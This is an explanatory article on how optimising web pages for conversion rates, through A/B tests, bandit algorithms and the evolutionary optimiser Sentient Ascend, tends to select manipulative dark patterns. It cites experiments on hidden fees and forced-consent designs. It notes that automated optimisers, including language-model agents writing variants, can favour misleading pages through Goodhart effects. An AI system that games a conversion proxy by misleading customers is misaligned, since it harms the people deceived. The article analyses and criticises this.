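# Risks of optimising a product for conversion rates with automated experiments

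## Conversion rates, A/B tests and automated optimisation

Conversion rate optimisation means changing a web page, app or message so that more of the people who see it do what the company wants, such as buying a product, starting a subscription or agreeing to data collection. The conversion rate is the share who do it. If 1,000 people see a page and 40 subscribe, the rate is 4%.

The standard tool is the A/B test, in which software randomly assigns visitors to different versions of a page, called variants, and compares what the groups do. One variant, the control, is normally the existing page. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, such as age, income and device, so a difference in behaviour too large to be due to chance must come from the page.

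Companies test changes because they are bad at predicting which ones will help. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft help, a third have no effect and a third make things worse. At Google and Bing, only 10–20% of experiments give positive results. Without tests, companies would release the harmful changes to every user and keep them, along with the ones that have no effect.

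Teams need a number to judge a test by. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) call this the overall evaluation criterion (OEC) in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on experiments. It is ideally a single measure, often a weighted combination, that a team can read within a week or two and that the company believes drives its long-term goals. The goals themselves, such as having a customer who is still content and paying in two years, take too long to measure to decide a test. Teams therefore rely on proxy metrics, such as the conversion rate, which are easy to measure and stand in for a goal that is not.

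A proxy metric can improve while the goal it stands for gets worse, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Kohavi and Thomke give the example of Bing, where worse search results lead people to type more queries and click more adverts. Both increases look like growth until users leave for another search engine. A common protection is a guardrail metric, which a winning variant must not worsen by more than a set amount. For a subscription page, it could be the share of new subscribers who ask for a refund within a month.

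A dark pattern is an interface design that uses deception, pressure or obstruction to steer users into choices they did not intend. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. Examples include a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order and a countdown timer on an offer that never ends. If a team judges its tests by conversion alone, a sign-up from a confused visitor counts as much as one from a keen visitor.

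### A worked example

For example, a company might show two versions of a subscription page to 70,000 visitors each. Version A, the existing page, gets 2,800 sign-ups, or 4.0%. Version B gets 3,010, or 4.3%. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, a relative gain (or "lift") of 7.5%.

Two groups of 70,000 would differ a little even if everyone saw the same page. The standard error measures how much. Pooling the groups gives an overall rate p of 5,810 / 140,000, or 4.15%, and then:

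SE = √( p(1 − p) × (1/70,000 + 1/70,000) ) = √( 0.0415 × 0.9585 × 2/70,000 ) ≈ 0.00107

Dividing the observed difference by the standard error gives the z-score:

z = 0.0030 / 0.00107 ≈ 2.8

If A and B had the same true conversion rate, about one test in 200 would produce a z-score at least this far from zero in either direction. That probability, about 0.005, is the p-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96. The p-value for B is well below that threshold.

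B very probably did bring in more sign-ups during those weeks, among the sort of people who visited, but the size of the gain is much less certain. The observed gain was 210 extra sign-ups per 70,000 visitors, with a 95% confidence interval from 64 to 356, or about 0.09 to 0.51 percentage points.

It is tempting to read the p-value as a 0.5% chance that B is no better than A. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found versions of this mistake in vendors' documentation and in books about A/B testing. The p-value starts from the assumption that there is no real difference. To get the chance that a significant result is a false alarm, one also has to know how often ideas work at all:

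false positive risk = (α/2)π / ( (α/2)π + (1 − β)(1 − π) )

Here α is the significance threshold, π is the share of tested ideas with no real effect, and 1 − β is the power, the chance that the test detects a real effect. The formula halves α because only improvements count as wins. Suppose one idea in ten works, the threshold is 0.05 and the power is 80%. The risk is then 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.08), or 22%. Kohavi (2022) lists that figure for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 5.9% for Microsoft, where a third of ideas succeed. B's p-value is well under the threshold, so its risk is lower than the average for significant results, but it need not equal 0.5%.

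The 7.5% lift also deserves some suspicion. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, several of whom have run tests at large companies, report in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026) that lifts are typically under 1% and rarely over 2 or 3%. They retested a published claim that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements raises clicks by 55%. The original experiment had 919 visits. Three repeats, with roughly two to three million users each, found lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. The paper's rule of thumb for avoiding such errors is that each version needs about 16σ²/δ² users, where σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 4.0% base rate and a difference of 0.3 points, that is 16 × 0.0384 / 0.003², or about 68,000. The subscription test was therefore large enough for an effect of the size it found,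 but a careful team would still repeat it.

The standard error, the z-score and the p-value are the same whatever the reason the extra 210 people signed up. B may have explained the product better, or it may have moved the sentence about automatic renewal below the button. In the second case, some of the 210 are unintended sign-ups, meaning conversions by people who did not mean to convert or did not know the terms.

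### From manual tests to bandit algorithms

In the example, a person wrote version B, set the length of the test and decided whether to adopt the winner. Software can take over each of these jobs.

A modest first step is the multivariate test, which varies several elements of a page at once. Three headlines, two button colours and two price layouts make 12 combinations. Testing elements together can reveal interactions that tests of one change at a time tend to miss. For example, a white button may do well on a coloured background and badly on a pale one. But giving each of the 12 combinations as many visitors as A and B had would take 840,000 people. The Taguchi method needs fewer because it tests only a balanced subset of the combinations. Four elements with three values each make 81 possible pages, of which it tests nine, chosen so that every value appears on three of them. Averaging the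 results from those three pages gives an estimate for the value. The estimate is sound only if the elements do not interact, yet finding interactions is much of the reason for testing them together.

Bandit algorithms change the share of visitors sent to each page design while the test is still running. They are named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide the coins between trying each machine and playing the one that has paid best so far. *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2019) applies this to web pages by treating each design as an arm and each visit as a pull, with a reward of 1 if the visitor converts and 0 otherwise. In one common method, Thompson sampling, the software counts the successes S and failures F for every page. For each new visitor,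 it draws a random number per page from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, which describes how plausible each conversion rate is given the page's record, and shows the page with the highest draw. Early on, the distributions are wide, so every page has a chance of being shown. As the counts grow, the distributions narrow and weaker pages are shown less and less.

Google Analytics (2013), whose testing tool then used a bandit, gave an example in which the old page converts at 4%, the new one converts at 5%, and 100 people visit a day. On day one each page gets about 50 visitors. Suppose the old page does better that day by chance, and now appears to have a 70% chance of being the better page. It then gets 70% of the visitors on day two, and the new page gets 30%. (Three sign-ups against two would be enough to put the old page at about 66%.) Each evening the software recalculates the split from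 all the visits to date, and over time more visitors are sent to the new page. In the simulated run the test ended after 66 days. A conventional test with a 95% chance of detecting the same difference needs 22,330 visitors, which would take 223 days. Over 500 simulated runs the bandit picked the right page 482 times.

The time saved grows with the number of variants. With six pages, the conventional test would take 919 days, while the bandit averaged 88. *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy* (Scott, 2014) explains that this matters economically because the main cost of an online experiment is opportunity cost, the sales a company forgoes by showing people the weaker page.

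Bandits can also be combined with multivariate designs. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2018) describes using one at Amazon to choose among possible layouts of a message promoting an Amazon service. After a week, conversions were 21% higher than with the median layout, though this is a weak baseline because a designer would presumably have picked a better layout than the median. More recent systems choose a layout separately for each visit. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a contextual bandit at the American retailer Target that selects a product-page layout for every session, based on features of the user, the item and its category. People at Target keep control of the design intent, but there is no longer a single winning page for a reviewer to check.

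### Evolutionary search: Sentient Ascend

A bandit algorithm still needs a list of candidates. Sentient Ascend generated its own candidates by imitating natural selection. Sentient Technologies began selling it in September 2016, and it later passed to a company named Evolv. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes its use on a site that connects visitors with online education programmes.

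The site's designers listed nine elements of a search form, such as its colours, button text and button shape, and permitted two to nine values for each, which made 381,024 possible pages. Ascend encoded each page as a "genome", a string recording each element's value. The first generation had 37 pages, each differing from the existing page in a single element, so that few visitors would see a very bad page. Ascend showed each page to around 2,000 live visitors and scored it by how well it converted. It then discarded the low scorers and made new pages from the high scorers through crossover and mutation. Crossover combines some elements of one page with the remaining elements of another, and mutation changes one element at random. Ascend tested the new pages on new visitors and repeated the cycle.

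Over 60 days and 599,008 user interactions, Ascend tried 111 pages, a tiny fraction of the possible pages. The best had an estimated conversion rate of 8.22%, against 5.61% for the original, a gain of 46.6%. The team then ran an ordinary A/B test on that page and measured a gain of 43.5%.

The second figure is better evidence, because the first comes from the same data used to pick the winner. At a true conversion rate of 5.6%, the measured rate for a page seen by 2,000 people has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the luckiest of 37 equally good pages would appear to convert at around 6.7%. Qiu and Miikkulainen, both at Sentient when they wrote, concede that the winner of such a search most likely "got lucky", and they propose a final bandit round among the best candidates to correct for this. The follow-up test avoids this bias, but it had only about 6,500 interactions.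 Even if all of them were split between the original and the winner, the plausible range for the gain would be roughly 20% to 65%. A large improvement is credible, but the test is too small to measure it to a decimal place.

*Ascend by Evolv* (Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues, 2020) lists gains for 11 customers in the product's first year, ranging from 9% for a payments company to 434% for a classic-car seller, with a median of 38%. These gains are far larger than the typical lift of under 1%. Part of the gap may be real, since Ascend changed many elements together, often on pages with more room to improve than Bing's. But the examples come from the people who built and sold the product, and some of the gap is probably due to luck and selection.

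The evolved pages looked different from the designers' own work. The winning form had a bright background and a more insistent button ("Get Started" instead of "Request Info"), and Miikkulainen and colleagues write that Ascend gave the page a sense of urgency that the original lacked. The designers began calling Ascend "the ugly widget generator". In *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation*, Miikkulainen (2020) treats the episode as evidence of machine creativity because the software found a design that works but that trained designers would have rejected on principle.

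The form may simply have been easier to notice, and bright colours and a clear button are not deceptive. But Ascend optimised for conversion, and the case study does not report how many of the extra visitors went on to enrol in a course or were glad they had. Ascend could only recombine headlines, colours and buttons that a person had already written and approved. That limit no longer applies when language-model agents write the variants and run the tests themselves.

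## Why choosing by conversion rate favours manipulative designs

A team that keeps whichever variant converts best can end up with a manipulative page even if nobody on the team wants one. Speicher (2021), in *Growth Marketing Considered Harmful*, describes an online shop that changed a button's label from "buy now" to "reserve and continue". Whoever wrote the new label may only have thought it sounded friendlier, but conversions rose because customers no longer understood that they were committing to a purchase.

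Speicher points out that an A/B test shows what users did but not why. If some variants happen to mislead people, and misleading people raises conversion, a team that selects variants by conversion rate will keep more misleading ones than it would by picking at random.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For a subscription business, pages with more sign-ups might also bring in more satisfied customers, but a team can rely on that pattern less once it selects pages for their sign-ups.

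Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. Regressional Goodhart comes from picking the option that scores highest on an imperfect measure. A high score usually reflects some real quality and some error, so the top scorer tends to be worse than its score suggests, like the luckiest page in an Ascend search. They consider this form unavoidable because no proxy matches its goal exactly.

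Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Cutting a checkout from six steps to three probably helps people who want to buy. A single tap that charges a stored card may raise purchases further, but partly because some people buy things by accident.

In the causal form, a company raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. People who turn on an app's notifications may stay longer because they already like the app. If the company turns notifications on by default, more people will have them, but those people will not like the app any better.

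Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aim differs from the company's. For example, a company might pay an outside marketer for each sign-up, and the marketer might then advertise a paid subscription as free. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

The adversarial form requires a person whose aims differ from the company's, but the other three can occur in a company where everyone wants satisfied customers.

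### A simple model of selection

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional form as a measure equal to the goal plus random noise. For conversion tests it helps to split the error in two, because the effect of a misleading page is not random and does not shrink as more people visit:

measured lift = B + M + E

B is genuine benefit, the extra conversions from people the variant helped. M is manipulation, the extra conversions from people it misled or pressured. E is noise. All three are in percentage points relative to the existing page. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so that a new variant is equally likely to be more or less manipulative than the existing page. The team tests n variants and keeps the one with the highest measured lift.

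For independent quantities, the variances add up, so the standard deviation of the measured lift is:

σ = √( σ_B² + σ_M² + σ_E² )

The winner's expected lift is m × σ, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Each component contributes to that lift in proportion to its variance. For manipulation:

expected manipulation in the winner = (σ_M² / σ²) × m × σ

The components that vary most between variants do most to decide which variant wins, so they make up most of the winner's lead.

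If the standard deviations are 0.3 points for benefit, 0.2 for manipulation and 0.2 for noise, the variances are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.17. On average, the winner's lift is then 53% benefit, 24% manipulation and 24% noise (percentages are rounded). These standard deviations are illustrative, although 0.2 points is about the noise in a test with 19,000 visitors per version on a page that converts at 4%.

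Easy improvements run out, however. A new site may have broken forms, slow pages and confusing menus, and fixing them helps almost everyone. If the standard deviation of benefit falls to 0.1 once these are fixed, and the others stay the same, the shares become 11% benefit, 44% manipulation and 44% noise, even though the team has not changed its methods or motives.

| Variants tested | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Winner's lift, early (points) | Of which manipulation | Winner's lift, late (points) | Of which manipulation |
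|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.03 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.34 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

Under these assumptions, testing more variants increases the amount of manipulation in the winner, but not the share of its conversion gain that comes from manipulation. Both increase when a team runs out of easy improvements, because manipulative variants are then compared with weaker alternatives.

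The noise in the winner's test estimate does not carry over when the winner goes live. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the gap between the chosen version's estimate and its true mean as one definition of the winner's curse. Manipulation makes up 31% of the winner's real gain in the early case and 80% in the late one.

Larger tests do not help with this. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, shows that averaging more judgements from fallible judges removes independent noise but leaves any bias that the judges share. Likewise, a bigger sample of visitors averages out luck, but a hidden renewal term misleads about the same proportion of people however many see it. If the late-stage team could remove noise completely, the best of 100 variants would contain 0.45 points of manipulation instead of 0.33, because luck would no longer let weaker variants win. The benefit would rise too,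 but only from 0.08 points to 0.11.

How realistic is the late case? Some evidence comes from Qubit, a seller of website personalisation software, which pooled the results of many retailers' tests in 2017. Digital Commerce 360 reports that only four of the 29 common techniques in the study raised revenue per visit by as much as 1% on average. Convert's *Meta-Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* gives the figures for the best performers:

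- scarcity messages such as "Only 3 left": +2.9%
- messages about what other customers are doing: +2.3%
- countdown timers: +1.5%
- messages that try to stop people leaving: +1.1%

Changing colours had no effect on average, and changing buttons lowered revenue by 0.2%. Marketing Dive reports a 0.2% gain from redesigning a page. These figures do not measure manipulation, since a message about stock levels can be true and useful. But the techniques with the largest average gains mostly work by putting some pressure on the buyer, while the cosmetic ones have almost no effect. This is roughly the situation in which the model predicts that choosing by conversion rate will favour manipulative designs.

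### When the tails are heavier

A/B tests produce extreme results more often than a normal distribution would. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence from Bing, Facebook and eBay that most ideas have tiny effects and a few have very large ones. Even in a mature product like Bing, these outliers account for a large part of the total gain.

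Whether testing more variants helps or harms users depends on whether the outliers are mostly real improvements or mostly tricks. Suppose one variant in 200 contains a trick worth 2 points, such as a "free trial" button with no mention of the charge that follows. A batch of ten variants has about a 5% chance of including such a trick, while a batch of 1,000 has a 99% chance. In the larger batch the trick will nearly always win, because the best of 1,000 ordinary variants in the early case averages only 1.34 points.

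In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that when the error in a measure is normally distributed, the measure's correlation with the goal among the top-scoring options weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. When the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, the correlation can turn negative, so that raising the measure further does harm. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that a measure with a 0.9 correlation to the goal may be unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 49% of options. To select the top 1% safely, as a team does when it keeps the best of 100 variants, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995.

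It is hard to tell from test records which situation a company is in. Azevedo and colleagues define an idea's "true quality" as its effect on a performance metric such as clicks or revenue. Their methods separate reliable effects from lucky ones, but a trick that reliably raises clicks would still count as high quality.

The model also treats benefit and manipulation as independent, which makes choosing by conversion rate look better than it is. Hiding a price, for example, can raise conversions while making the page less useful.

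### What makes the problem worse

Most tests end before the harm to users appears. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said tests usually last between three days and three months. An earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most tests last two weeks or less. Someone who starts a 30-day free trial without noticing that it renews will not be charged until after a two-week test has ended.

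Short tests may be less of a problem than critics assume, though. The experts agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. Microsoft could not find a test in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

The exceptions are more worrying, because they involve content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality filters, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active on most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered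 and was higher than in the comparison group.

The reassuring figures also compare a company's metrics with the same metrics later. A person who forgets about a subscription and pays for two years counts as a success at two weeks and at two years. A longer test would not reveal the harm unless the team also measured something else, such as refunds or whether subscribers ever use the service.

Conversion rate doesn't measure all of a design's effects. *Profit over Proxies* (2025) describes a hypothetical larger "Buy Now" button that raises clicks by 10% but lowers the average order value enough to cancel the gain. The company bears that loss, so it has a reason to look for it. When a page misleads people, however, much of the harm falls on customers, who lose money and spend time on the phone asking for it back. Some falls on a support team with a separate budget.

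An average conversion rate can also hide which users a design harms. *PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring proxy metrics, warns that a proxy can look sound overall and still be misleading for some groups of users. In the earlier subscription example, version B raised the conversion rate from 4.0% to 4.3%. If all the extra sign-ups came from one visitor in ten, perhaps people reading in a second language, that group's rate would have risen from 4% to 7%, but the overall figure would look like a modest improvement for everyone.

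Companies also tend to improve their products in small steps. Kohavi and colleagues report that 250 experiments on Airbnb search over a year and a half raised conversion by 6% in total, and that the average successful experiment added 0.3%. That implies about 20 successes, which fits the 8% success rate for Airbnb search in their 2022 paper. Manipulative changes can build up in the same way, though there is no reason to think that Airbnb's changes were manipulative.

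For example, suppose that 80% of new subscribers notice that their plan renews automatically. A team then adopts 20 changes, such as a paler font, a longer paragraph and a bigger button, each of which causes 3% of the people who would still have noticed to miss it. After all 20, only 44% notice. No single change lowers the figure by more than 2.4 percentage points, so a reviewer who compares each variant with the page it replaced would find little to object to. Automated search can accumulate small losses in the same way, because software like Ascend builds each generation of pages from the winners of the last.

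Manipulative designs are harder to remove than to adopt, because a clearer design can lower the conversion rate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a large German online shop had long delays and told customers about them only after payment, which angered many. Speicher reports that when the shop moved the warning to an earlier page, both complaints and conversions fell. Amazon had the same problem when it tested clearer sign-up pages for its Prime membership.

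Suppose version B in the subscription example won only because it moved the renewal notice below the button. If the team later tested moving the notice back, sign-ups would fall from 3,010 to 2,800 per 70,000 visitors. The report would show a statistically significant loss of 7%, and someone would have to argue for accepting it.

In Speicher's experience, a better user experience raises conversions far more often than it lowers them, and most clear pages probably do well in tests. Choosing by conversion rate favours manipulative designs in the minority of cases where a sale depends on the customer not knowing something.

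### How growth hacking and A/B testing fed dark patterns

The history of dark patterns fits this account fairly well. Shops have always used tricks, from prices just below a round number to false closing-down sales. From the 1970s, psychologists and behavioural economists worked out why these tricks work. They showed, for example, that an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for a bottle of wine. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that governments and employers could use these findings to steer people towards choices that were good for them. They did not foresee how eagerly businesses would use them against their customers.

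Technology start-ups developed growth hacking, a style of marketing that uses programming, design and data to gain users quickly. An early example is Hotmail, which launched in 1996 and added an advert for itself to the bottom of every email its users sent. Later examples were more aggressive. From 2011 to 2014, LinkedIn used people's address books to send their contacts repeated invitations, and it settled a class action over the practice. When growth slowed, companies used the same skills to get more money, data and attention from their existing users.

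Behavioural research supplied general principles, such as that people copy one another and dislike missing out, but A/B testing let designers try out specific messages on a hotel website, such as "7 people are looking at this hotel right now", and keep the ones that worked. Designers could also use it to find out things they could not settle by argument, such as how long a fake countdown should run to make shoppers hurry without panicking. Testing was already routine at large companies by 2009, when the designer Douglas Bowman complained that a team at Google was comparing 41 shades of blue.

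In those cases somebody chose to use pressure and testing refined it, but testing can also lead to a dark pattern that nobody chose. If a search engine tries several sizes for the word "Sponsored" above its adverts, the smallest may get the most clicks because fewer people notice it. The team may have thought it was only testing visual style. Google once changed its labels in a way that made adverts harder to tell from ordinary results, and it withdrew the design after public complaints. The company would have seen any rise in clicks at once, but would have needed much longer to measure a loss of trust.

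### Whether incentives are to blame

Some people who run experiments for a living think testing is the wrong thing to blame for manipulative designs. They argue that a company that profits from confused customers will try to confuse them whether or not it runs tests. Without A/B testing, it would copy its competitors. On this view, a test only shows which designs serve the company's existing goals, and the remedy is to change those goals.

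There is good evidence for part of this. False closing-down sales are much older than the web. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur and Acar, 2019) reports 1,818 dark patterns on about 11,000 shopping websites and identifies 22 companies that sold them ready-made. A small shop can add a misleading timer with a few lines of someone else's code, without running an experiment.

In the model, incentives determine what goes into the score, and testing determines how strongly the company selects on it. If the score counted only genuine benefit, testing more variants would find better pages. If the team adopted a single variant without comparing it to others, manipulation would not be expected to increase, because the model assumes that new variants are on average no more manipulative than the existing page. The objection is strongest against that assumption, because pressure to raise sales, rather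 than testing, leads designers to propose more manipulative variants to begin with.

But testing can also lead a company to adopt manipulative designs that it would not otherwise have chosen. Without testing, someone has to think of a trick, expect it to work and be willing to use it, and many people with poor incentives would still refuse to deceive customers on purpose. If the company runs tests, someone can suggest "reserve and continue" for an innocent reason, and the company may adopt it because it raises the conversion rate. Nobody has to decide to deceive customers, and consumer law often applies without proof that anybody did. A measured gain also makes the design harder to oppose, because a colleague with misgivings has to argue against an estimate of lost sales.

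Copying also depends partly on testing, because shops that have never run a test can learn from published results, such as Qubit's, which techniques are worth buying.

The objection is right that banning A/B tests would be a poor remedy. Companies would still have an incentive to mislead people, and they would lose the best available way to find out whether a new page causes refunds or complaints. It is harder to say how much testing adds to this incentive. A good study would compare similar companies before and after they began running experiments. The crawl by Mathur and Acar recorded what the shops' pages displayed, not how each shop arrived at its design.

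## How much manipulation raises conversion and what it costs users

Researchers have compared manipulative designs with plain ones in randomised experiments. The most effective manipulative designs raise conversion many times as much as an ordinary improvement, which raises it by less than 1%, but some well-known tricks do very little.

### Accepting an unwanted service

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, describe two large experiments on representative samples of Americans. In the first, nearly 2,000 people filled in a survey about privacy and then learned that they had a place on an identity theft protection plan, free at first and then charged monthly. The plan did not exist and nobody paid for it. Everyone could refuse, but some people had to work harder than others to do so:

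- The neutral group simply chose between accepting and declining.
- The mild group chose between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who picked the second had to confirm that they did not want to protect their data.
- The aggressive group also had to sit through pages about identity theft, with a forced wait on each, and then answer a confusingly worded question.

About 11% of the neutral group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of the mild group and 42% of the aggressive group. Because people were assigned to the designs at random, more than half of the sign-ups in the mild group, and nearly three-quarters in the aggressive group, probably came from people who would have refused a plain offer. Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 made no significant difference, which suggests that many people were not weighing the offer at all.

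An ordinary change of wording has a far smaller effect. *A delivery cue helped more shoppers move to the next checkout step* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a test on a sports retailer's website with 424,807 visitors. When the button on the product page referred to delivery, 57.47% of visitors moved on to the next page, compared with 56.82% when it referred to purchase. The test measured progress to the next page, so the effect on completed orders may have been smaller still.

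By the 16σ²/δ² rule of thumb, a team would need about 93,000 visitors per version to detect a difference of that size, but only about 80 to detect the effect of the mild design. An optimiser given both kinds of variant will therefore identify the manipulative one as effective long before it has enough data to show whether the honest one works.

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately in their second experiment, with about 3,800 people. The most effective were hiding information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse. Emotionally loaded language and claims about what other people were choosing worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act now did not make them more likely to buy.

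*SusBench* (2026), a much smaller study, produced a similar ranking. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues wrote software that inserted dark patterns into the live pages of 55 websites, and asked 29 people to carry out tasks on them. Most participants did not realise that the researchers had added anything. Participants avoided shaming messages, fake reviews, forced unrelated steps and misleadingly prominent buttons more than 85% of the time, but avoided pre-ticked options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. Five AI agents that browse the web on a user's behalf were also most susceptible to these last three.

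The percentages are rough because they come from only 29 people. But the two studies used different methods, and both found that the strongest tactics are the ones people tend not to notice. According to *Explaining dark pattern* (Rijo, 2026), the manipulation is in how the screen is structured, and every price and disclosure on it can be accurate.

The aggressive design in the identity theft experiment made users angry, but the mild one, which more than doubled acceptance, did not. A company that watched only for complaints would probably drop the aggressive design and keep the mild one.

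Nobody in these experiments was spending their own money, and someone who clicks "accept" to get to the end of a survey might take more care in a shop. The best check on this comes from a company that hid part of its prices from real customers.

### Fees that appear at checkout

Until August 2015, the ticket resale website StubHub included its fees, about 15% of the ticket price, in the prices it first showed visitors. Late that month, it ran a test in which half of its American visitors saw prices without fees until the checkout page. Blake, Moshary and colleagues analysed the results, which cover several million people, in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020).

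Visitors who saw the fees late spent almost 21% more. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5.4% more. Some of the extra money went on better seats. A percentage fee adds the most to the most expensive tickets, so hiding it makes them look like better value than they are. Blake and colleagues estimate that these upgrades account for at least 28% of the rise in revenue.

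Of the visitors who weren't shown the fees at first, 28% clicked on a ticket, compared with 24% of those who saw full prices. Many then left when the fee appeared, and only 19% of those who reached the final step bought a ticket, compared with 33% in the other group. Total purchases still rose because so many more people had reached that step.

After seeing the full price, a buyer could go back and choose a cheaper ticket. For example, someone with $100 to spend who had picked a $100 ticket and then saw a total of $115 could have looked for one listed at $87. Fewer than a quarter of buyers went back to look for a cheaper ticket. Those who did still had to work out the fee on each new ticket. People in the late-fee group were twice as likely as the others to look at three or more listings.

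An earlier StubHub test supports the result. In 2012, when the site normally showed fees late, it displayed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, and the tickets they bought were lower in the price range. The evidence on purchases is weaker than in 2015 (p = 0.076), but the test used a different design. Each match had only one kind of pricing, so a fan who switched from a phone to a laptop would have seen the same prices on both.

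Hiding a fee does not always increase sales, however. Blake and colleagues describe a field experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and others with more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema. Hiding the surcharge for 3D films until checkout led more people to start a purchase, but more also dropped out at the end, and the two effects cancelled out. One plausible reason is that a cinema customer has usually already chosen a film and needs to make only one decision about the price, whereas a StubHub customer is comparing hundreds of seats and has to start again if the chosen one costs too much.

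The cinema's test would have counted as a success if the cinema had measured how many people began a purchase. A team that counts clicks instead of completed sales can therefore adopt a manipulative design that annoys customers and earns nothing.

### Agreeing to be tracked

On a consent banner, a conversion is a visitor agreeing to let a website, and often its advertising partners, collect data about them. There is less evidence on these banners. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Nouwens and others in which removing the opt-out button from a cookie banner raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. People could still refuse, but only on a second page. The "Other options" button in the identity theft experiment worked the same way.

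Nouwens and colleagues had only 40 participants, so the exact figure is uncertain. They found no effect from blocking the page until the visitor answered, compared with placing the notice at the edge. The effort of refusing seems to have mattered more than the interruption.

Someone who agrees to tracking by accident receives no bill and may never find out, so they have no reason to complain or reverse the decision. By contrast, a StubHub customer sees the fee before paying, and someone with an unwanted subscription may eventually notice it on a bank statement.

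### Whether experience and warnings help

StubHub users may have learned to see through hidden fees, but only a little. Hiding the fee raised spending by about 21% among new visitors and 15% among those with at least ten earlier visits. Experience may not explain this difference, because frequent visitors may also differ from other people in income or in how much they want the tickets.

StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase to all buyers on September 1, 2015. Over the next three months, buyers who had already seen fees shown late during the test spent about as much as buyers seeing this for the first time. This second check for learning therefore gives no clear sign that earlier experience made buyers spend more carefully.

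Warnings are not a dependable remedy either. A shop can make one product look more attractive by choosing what to put beside it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Warnings did not consistently undo the influence of product lineups*, describes two experiments with electric toothbrushes and wireless headphones in which some people were told that the line-up might be steering them. One warning weakened one effect in a laboratory comparison, but warnings did not consistently remove the influence. This was a mild form of steering, and a specific warning such as "this plan renews at $38.99 a month" might work better than a general one.

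Manipulative design affects some groups more than others. In the identity theft experiment, less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild design. Guo and colleagues cite work by Koh and Seah in which countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older people. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) gives survey figures in which about 26% of British consumers said they had taken out a subscription by accident. The figure was 46% both among people with mental health issues and among those receiving Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes.

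The survey results mean that the people who can least afford the cost of a confusing page probably bear the most of it. They do not prove that design caused the difference, since illness or money worries can make anyone more likely to miss a renewal date.

### How common these designs are

The crawl by Mathur and Acar remains a useful baseline, though it dates from 2019. Their software visited about 53,000 product pages and found dark patterns on 1,254 shops, or 11.1% of those sampled. More popular shops were more likely to have them. The true share must have been higher, because the software read only text and could not detect, for example, a refusal button in pale grey.

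*UK shopping study finds pressure cues vary across platforms and stages* (Salvador, 2026) reports a more recent count that the British government commissioned. Researchers followed set tasks through 630 simulated shopping journeys on seven platforms and recorded every feature that could shape a decision. They found an average of 15.7 different features per journey. Games and prize draws, such as spinning a wheel to reveal a discount, appeared in 0% to 99% of journeys, depending on the platform. Pop-ups and prompts ranged from 0% to 87%.

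The two studies counted different things, so their figures do not show that manipulation has spread from 11% of shops to all of them. The British researchers included customer reviews, which appeared on 96% of the product pages they reached, and messages confirming that an item had gone into the basket, which appeared in 81% of journeys at that stage. Both can help shoppers. The researchers did not measure how people responded or whether any feature harmed them. The wide ranges still show that a large platform can do business without pop-ups or games.

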